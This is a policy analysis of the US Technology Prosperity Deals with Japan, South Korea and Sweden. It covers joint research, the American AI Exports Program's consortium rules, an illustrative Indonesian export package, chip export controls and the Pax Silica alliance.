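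American and Korean officials have discussed satellite navigation since 2018, according to their *Joint Statement On Civil Global Navigation Satellite Systems Cooperation*. A technical working group on making the Korean system compatible with GPS first met in Seoul on 20 March 2023, as the Office of Space Commerce's *Joint Announcement on GPS-KPS Technical Working Group Meeting* (2023) reported.

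The same caution applies to Japan. In October 2026 the two governments issued a joint statement on progress under their deal, which IANS's *US, Japan deepen technology partnership* (2026) summarizes. The statement includes NASA's Roman space telescope, which launched in August after years of construction and to which Japan contributed optical parts and ground stations. It also includes fusion research at JT-60SA, which was already operating, and at the DIII-D facility in the United States.

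### New work with Japan

The largest new project is in AI-assisted science. In January 2026, the US Department of Energy and Japan's science ministry signed a statement of intent on AI for scientific discovery, high-performance computing and quantum technology. On 4 June, the two agencies and Japan's economy ministry announced a five-year research partnership worth $1 billion, with half from each country, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership*. The partnership made Japan the first foreign partner in the Genesis Mission, the department's program to speed up research with AI.

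Eleven joint teams bring together 12 American national laboratories and 12 Japanese research institutions. Their subjects include quantum information, fusion, biotechnology, new materials and particle physics. The teams can use the department's supercomputers and Japan's Fugaku. In one of the first planned projects, RIKEN, the University of Tokyo and Japan's National Institute for Materials Science would work with American laboratories on labs run by AI and robots.

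It is hard to tell how much of this the memorandum caused. The U.S. Department of Energy describes the partnership as building on the deal, but the Genesis Mission began only after the Tokyo signing. Unlike the Japanese text, the British one includes automated laboratories and a role for the Energy Department. Japan has in effect obtained a kind of cooperation that Britain had in writing before Washington suspended its deal. The memorandum probably helped by showing officials in both countries that their leaders wanted joint projects, and by giving those projects a political label. The funding is still only planned, and the American share depends on Congress continuing to fund the department's research.

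The work on medicines has a clearer link to the deal. In March the White House announced that the two countries were cooperating on drug and biotechnology supply chains under the deal. By October they had chosen a set of essential active ingredients, the substances that make a medicine work, for a first analysis of where supply could fail. Their drug regulators had also set up a platform to share information about advanced manufacturing, IANS reports. Officials were able to complete these modest steps within a year because drawing up a list and exchanging information do not require research grants, which Donovan expected to take time.

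Other parts of the October statement are still only plans. On quantum technology, the governments committed to cooperate on supply chains, measurement standards and the use of quantum sensors in healthcare. They also plan joint research on "physical SI" (the statement uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI), which would combine Japanese robots and industrial data with American AI models. They plan exchanges, joint challenges and a map of the supply chain as well.

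Kratsios had met Furukawa Toshiharu, Onoda's successor as science minister, in Kyoto on 4 October to review progress, although the Japanese deal requires no reviews. On 2 October the two governments had signed a protocol extending their 1988 science agreement indefinitely. This ended the uncertainty over the agreement and confirmed Donovan's guess that they meant to renew it. The protocol also revised the agreement's protections for intellectual property, a subject that matters for the joint teams but that the memorandum omits.

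Donovan's warning therefore looks too cautious about how soon work with Japan could start. The Energy Department and its partners went from a statement of intent to 11 teams in about five months, probably because many of the institutions already had ties. RIKEN, for instance, also signed a memorandum on new computing designs with Argonne National Laboratory, Fujitsu and Nvidia, which the White House announced in March. The warning still applies to scientific results, since the announcements describe teams, facilities and budgets, and it is too early to expect findings from groups formed in June.

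### Slower progress with South Korea

South Korea has a working group under its deal and Japan does not, but the Korean deal has produced less new research. South Korea and the United States agreed to launch the group in February 2026, nearly four months after the signing. It includes officials and experts, and the Korean science ministry and the US State Department coordinate it, according to The Asia Business Daily. It covers every field in the memorandum, including AI, research security, space and basic research. The group first met in April, and officials discussed its progress in Washington in August.

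During the same August visit, Koo Hyuk-chae, a Korean vice minister of science, signed a statement of interest with Darío Gil, the US Energy Department's under secretary for science. It covers high-energy physics and nuclear physics (the study of atomic nuclei, not nuclear power). According to The Korea Times, the two sides would look for ways to cooperate on large research facilities and scientific computing, and would set up a joint quantum committee to carry out the agreement. This closely matches the memorandum's language on large-scale projects. But a statement of interest is an early step, roughly where Japan was in January, and this one had no budget or list of teams.

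Space cooperation has moved further. In April 2026 the Korean space agency and NASA agreed on work that includes LVRAD, a Korean instrument due to fly to the Moon's south pole in 2030 on a lander built by the American company Intuitive Machines. The Asia Business Daily's *Korea-U.S. Space Alliance Advances to Lunar Missions* describes the project as South Korea's first direct entry into NASA's commercial lunar transport network. The project fits the deal's clause on private lunar deliveries, but the two agencies already worked together and may have reached the agreement without the deal. The project's schedule supports Donovan's view, because the first data would arrive about five years after the Gyeongju signing.

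The working group's results are due at the twelfth meeting of the US–Korean joint science committee, planned for late 2026, more than a year after the memorandum was signed, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2026). The Asia Business Daily's *Korea and U.S. Sign 'Technology Prosperity Deal (TPD)'* reported at the signing that the governments intended to work out concrete plans at that meeting, in Washington.

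## How do the deals serve the US plan to export AI?

The export clauses in the Technology Prosperity Deals come from a strategy that the Trump administration published three months before it signed the deals with Japan and South Korea. The strategy is meant to get other countries to run their AI on American chips and models instead of Chinese ones.

### The strategy

*America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, calls for turning the American lead in data centers, chips and models into "an enduring global alliance" while stopping adversaries from "free-riding" on American investment. The international part of the plan therefore combines exports to allies with stricter enforcement of export controls. This part also discusses aligning "protection measures" with allies, a term that later appeared in the Japanese and Korean memoranda.

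On 23 July 2025, Trump signed an order giving the commerce secretary 90 days to establish the American AI Exports Program. It also made the secretary of state responsible for developing a government-wide export strategy. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), says spreading American AI would strengthen relationships with allies and "secure our continued technological dominance".

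The State Department's tasks under the order closely resemble parts of the memoranda. The department is to help partner countries develop "pro-innovation" rules on AI and data that suit American systems, and all three deals have a clause on pro-innovation policy. The department is also to study foreign regulations that make American products less competitive. The White House's complaint about Korean barriers to data hosting is an example of that work.

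Before any of the deals existed, Kratsios presented the exports as diplomacy, telling ministers in South Korea in August 2025 that he hoped AI would be "a powerful tool for bilateral diplomacy" (*Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*, 2025). On 21 October, the day the 90 days ran out, the Commerce Department asked the public for comments on the program, the law firm Mintz (2025) reported.

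A week later, Kratsios also tied the Japanese deal to the Action Plan in his Tokyo speech, where he rejected "global governance of AI innovation" in favor of bilateral agreements, according to McKenzie. He again rejected global governance in New Delhi in February 2026, this time in favor of "real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Sovereignty usually means that a country controls the AI it relies on. A government that buys an American stack can keep the machines and data at home, but it still needs American companies for new chips and better models.

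### How the program works

Groups of companies, called consortia, propose packages to the Commerce Department. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) gives the detailed rules. Each consortium needs a lead company, the "anchor member", which must be American and can't be the subsidiary of a foreign parent. The consortium names at least one target country or region but doesn't need a buyer.

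A package must cover five layers, and foreign firms have much more freedom in some than in others. The rules deny membership to companies from "countries of concern", a legal category that includes China.

| Layer | Contents | Role open to Japanese and Korean firms |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips, servers, storage, cloud services, networking | Can supply parts; can be the largest supplier only by exception, and only in their home country |
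| Data | Pipelines and labeling | Can lead |
| Models | AI models and systems | Model owners must normally be at least 51 percent American; exceptions for home-country sales and some open-weight models |
| Security | Protection of models and systems | Can lead |
| Applications | Software for hospitals, schools, banks and other users | Can lead |

A package normally meets the content test for hardware if at least 51 percent of the hardware layer's value comes from manufacturing in the United States. The test depends on where companies make the hardware, so memory from a Korean-owned factory in Indiana would count as American, while a processor designed in California and made in Taiwan would count only in part. The commerce secretary makes the final decision based on the national interest, so a package below 51 percent can still qualify and one above it can still fail.

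A foreign company allowed by exception to lead on hardware or models is called a "National Champion Enterprise". A Korean model developer could have this role in a package for South Korea but not in one for Indonesia. A consortium may also use an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from a friendly country if a majority American-owned company deploys and supports it.

The department puts the packages it selects on a "menu" that American officials show to foreign buyers. Officials may also introduce the companies to foreign governments, review their export licenses sooner and refer them to federal lenders. The July 2025 order lists the financial tools as loans and guarantees, equity investments, political risk insurance and money for feasibility studies. *Promoting the Stack*, an explainer by the Washington think tank IAPS, names the Export-Import Bank and the International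 Development Finance Corporation among the agencies involved. Selection does not guarantee a loan or a license, and the government can still support companies outside the program.

### Results by late 2026

The Commerce Department accepted proposals from 1 April to 30 June 2026 and received 78, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026). David Fogel of the department said this was three times what officials had expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials also warned that the Commerce and State departments had too few staff for this kind of commercial diplomacy.

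The Commerce Department named the first 33 consortia on 16 November (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, using the administration's new term for AI, "super intelligence". The department had intended to decide on each complete proposal within 60 days, which would have put the last decisions in about mid-September. The staff shortage may explain some of the delay.

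Salesforce, an American business software company, leads one of the 33. Its package runs on its own cloud system, using infrastructure in the United States. Salesforce's subsidiary Informatica manages the data, and the AI agents run on models from Salesforce and other developers. None of the components Stan lists is Japanese or Korean.

Salesforce also says that its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. If it wins another foreign contract, it will be hard to tell whether the program helped. In *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) had warned in June against using the program to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway, and argued that the administration should use it as economic statecraft instead. The rules go some way towards this, since a proposal has a stronger case if American support could sway a buyer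 who is also considering Chinese technology. But the department does not rank proposals, and every one it finds to be in the national interest goes on the menu.

On 30 November the department opened a further phase for single deals, in which companies don't have to offer the full stack. This could suit Japanese and Korean firms better, since a specialist supplier is more likely to win a buyer who wants only a data center or only hospital software.

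### What each government wants

Japan and South Korea are suppliers to the United States as well as customers. The US AI industry needs their memory chips and chipmaking machines, and the US government wants their help in keeping both from China. Mintz described the Asian deals of October 2025 as part of an effort to build an American-led AI alliance and coordinate export controls within it. The memoranda address both goals in the same chapter, which covers joint exports and protection measures.

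South Korea wants to become one of the world's top three AI powers. Ha Jung-woo, vice chair of its national AI strategy committee, presented the plan to American companies in Seoul in November 2026, according to *암참, 하정우 AI전략위 부위원장과 한·미 AI 협력 강화 논의* (황, 2026). The government's plan centers on three large projects, on semiconductors, AI data centers and "physical AI", meaning robots and other machines that AI controls.

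American companies can help with all of these, as investors and as buyers. Before the Gyeongju summit, multinational companies pledged to invest $6 billion in South Korea, including a project by Amazon's cloud business that President Lee Jae Myung called the country's largest-ever greenfield investment, according to BowerGroupAsia. Korean chipmakers announced far larger sales in July 2026, as Lee visited San Francisco to meet the heads of OpenAI, Nvidia and other companies. Their deals to supply American technology firms were worth $950 billion, according to The Jakarta Post's *South Korean chipmakers to supply US tech firms in $950b deals* (2026). Because American AI uses Korean memory, a memorandum that promotes it abroad also increases demand for that memory.

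Japan's aims are less explicit. It is strong in chipmaking equipment, materials and robots, so it gains when allied factories expand, whoever designs the chips. It also wants more of those factories at home. Lee (2026), in *US, Japan emerge as Korean chipmakers' production bases amid AI boom*, reports that Japan's subsidies and its network of suppliers such as Tokyo Electron make it attractive to Samsung and SK Hynix. The chairman of SK Group called Japan a "very attractive" candidate for joint production with Kioxia, a Japanese memory maker.

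Japan and South Korea also had a simpler reason to sign. They were negotiating with Trump over tariffs and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment, and a memorandum with no obligations was an easy way to show goodwill.

### A package for Indonesia

The Korean memorandum looks to possible export deals "across Asia and beyond". An invented example shows how one might work under the program's rules.

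Suppose Indonesia's health ministry wants AI to help doctors in public hospitals read X-rays. An American cloud company leads the consortium and supplies the servers, and an American developer supplies a general-purpose model. A Korean company provides the X-ray software, and a Japanese company provides networking equipment. The servers also contain Korean memory chips made with Japanese machines.

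Suppose the hardware layer costs $100 million, of which $55 million is American content, $25 million is South Korean memory and $20 million is Japanese networking equipment. The American share is 55 percent, so the package meets the content test. If memory prices rise by 40 percent, the memory costs $35 million and the layer costs $110 million. The American share falls to 50 percent, just below the threshold, even though the equipment is the same. The Commerce Department could accept the package anyway or ask for changes, and the obvious change would be to buy memory made in the United States.

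The chips may also need an export license. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring one for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule exempts buyers headquartered in the United States if they meet reporting requirements, so the American cloud company could bring in the chips without a license if it owned the data center in Jakarta. A Japanese telecom company would need a license to do the same, although the package's place on the menu might speed up the review. Either owner would also have to check whether Chinese companies were renting large amounts of computing power.

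Federal agencies could lend money for the project or insure it. The program's rules cover only American financing, so Japan and South Korea would have to arrange any support from their own export banks separately.

The memoranda would play a modest part in such a sale. They give embassies a reason to promote the package together, and officials in each country know whom to contact. But the program's eligibility rules give no preference to firms from countries that signed a Technology Prosperity Deal, so a French software company could take the Korean company's place on the same terms.

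### Dependence, rivalry and controls

A partner government that promotes American AI abroad may strengthen its own companies' competitors. There is some basis for this worry, because the rules normally require that American owners control the model, which other companies build on and which is hard to replace later. South Korea wants to be a top-three AI power, but under these rules its model developers can lead only at home unless they release their models openly and let an American company deploy them.

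The dependence is mutual in hardware, however. American AI companies would not have agreed to buy $950 billion of Korean chips if they could easily do without them. The memoranda neither require Japan or South Korea to buy American models nor prevent them from supporting their own. The danger to both countries is mainly in software, where the program could help American companies keep their large lead.

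Suppliers of "joint" exports can also be rivals. SK Hynix and Samsung compete with the American company Micron in memory chips, and a rule that favors American-made content gives Micron an advantage unless the Korean companies build factories in the United States. They are trying to do so, but Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, notes that a possible $45 billion SK Hynix investment in New York was facing resistance in November. Japan and the United States are also competing for the same Korean factories, Japan with subsidies and the United States with incentives and possible tariff relief.

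Rivals can benefit from the same AI exports, partly because they often sell parts of the same product. Two memory makers can compete for a contract and still both gain if more countries buy AI servers. This reasoning works well for components but less well for cloud services, where the buyer usually picks one operator and the November license rule openly favors American companies over Japanese and Korean ones.

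The same rule shows how promoting sales can conflict with restricting them. The Commerce Department announced it on 15 November and named the 33 export consortia the next day. The department was therefore offering American AI worldwide while making it harder to send chips to five large markets, four of them in Southeast Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security states in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the United States promotes its technology for legitimate commercial use while keeping sensitive technology from those who would exploit it. This is reasonable in principle, because a seller that checks its customers can export more advanced chips with less risk, and legitimate buyers lose only some time.

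American sales to China make the reply harder to accept. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved the export of about 880,000 advanced AI chips to China, roughly a quarter of the number that Nvidia and AMD had applied to sell. *中 AI 막는다던 美⋯군사 연계 기업에도 칩 수출 허가* (정, 2026) takes the figures from documents released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee. About 272,000 of the chips were for four companies now on the Pentagon's list of firms with links to the Chinese military, though three of them were added only after the approvals. The department says it reviewed applications case by case, and Nvidia says it has stopped supplying the chips. Even so, Japanese and Korean firms that give up Chinese sales at Washington's request can point out that Washington was approving American sales there.

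### Sweden, Qatar and Pax Silica

Sweden signed its Technology Prosperity Deal in May 2026. The text, which the White House published, has the usual non-binding language and 180-day notice period, and took effect on signature. Most of its content reflects Swedish industry. The AI chapter also covers telecommunications, including 5G, 6G and undersea cables through the Arctic. Sweden is home to Ericsson, one of the few large makers of mobile network equipment outside China.

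The Swedish export clause is more practical than the earlier ones. Under it, the governments would promote "trusted technology stacks" with tools "such as export financing and support" to speed up adoption in third countries. The program in the Indonesian example offered only American financing, while this clause concerns both governments. Financing matters because a buyer choosing between an Ericsson network and a Chinese one often cares as much about the loan as about the equipment. The clause commits no money, and the words "as appropriate" let each government decide case by case.

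The Swedish deal omits the AI institutes and the evaluation of advanced models, which were in all three earlier deals. It also has no clause on pro-innovation AI policy. This is probably because Sweden belongs to the European Union, which makes most of the AI law that applies there, and the memorandum requires cooperation to respect EU rules. The lack of testing also suggests that Washington regards exports as essential to these deals and testing as optional. In place of testing, the deal has a chapter on defense innovation and a long one on security, which covers investment screening and the disclosure of foreign funding.

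Washington used a different format with Qatar. In November 2026 the Commerce Department signed an "SI Partnership" that allows the export of tens of billions of dollars of advanced chips, according to the department's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Qatar has money and energy but no chip industry, and it most wants permission to buy chips, for which Japan and South Korea did not need a technology memorandum.

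Washington also works with allies in groups, despite Kratsios's preference for bilateral agreements. The main group is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025. Japan and South Korea were among the first to sign its declaration. It aims to build supply chains for AI, from critical minerals to chips and models, among the United States and friendly countries. In August 2026 the department added a program to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

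Pax Silica suits supply chains better than bilateral memoranda do, because American processors, Korean memory and Japanese machines all contribute to the same servers, and a shortage in one country quickly affects the others. The three countries' ministers also issued a joint statement in September 2026. The bilateral deals are better suited to laboratories, satellites and other projects that need only two governments. Kratsios evidently objects to global bodies in which China has a say, not to groups that the United States leads.

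In August 2026 Washington was preparing to require members of its own groups to stay out of Chinese ones. China had launched a World AI Cooperation Organization in July, and the State Department drafted a letter to 35 countries that had signed a joint statement on AI in June, including Japan and South Korea. *美, 한국 등 35개국에 "中 AI 진영과 양다리 안돼"* (박, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the draft letter included a warning that they could lose their place in the American-led coalition if they also joined the Chinese one. Kazakhstan was the only country known to belong to both. The State Department had not yet sent the letter and could still change its wording. A Technology Prosperity Deal could not impose such a condition, because it is not binding, but Washington could enforce the condition by excluding a partner from Pax Silica.
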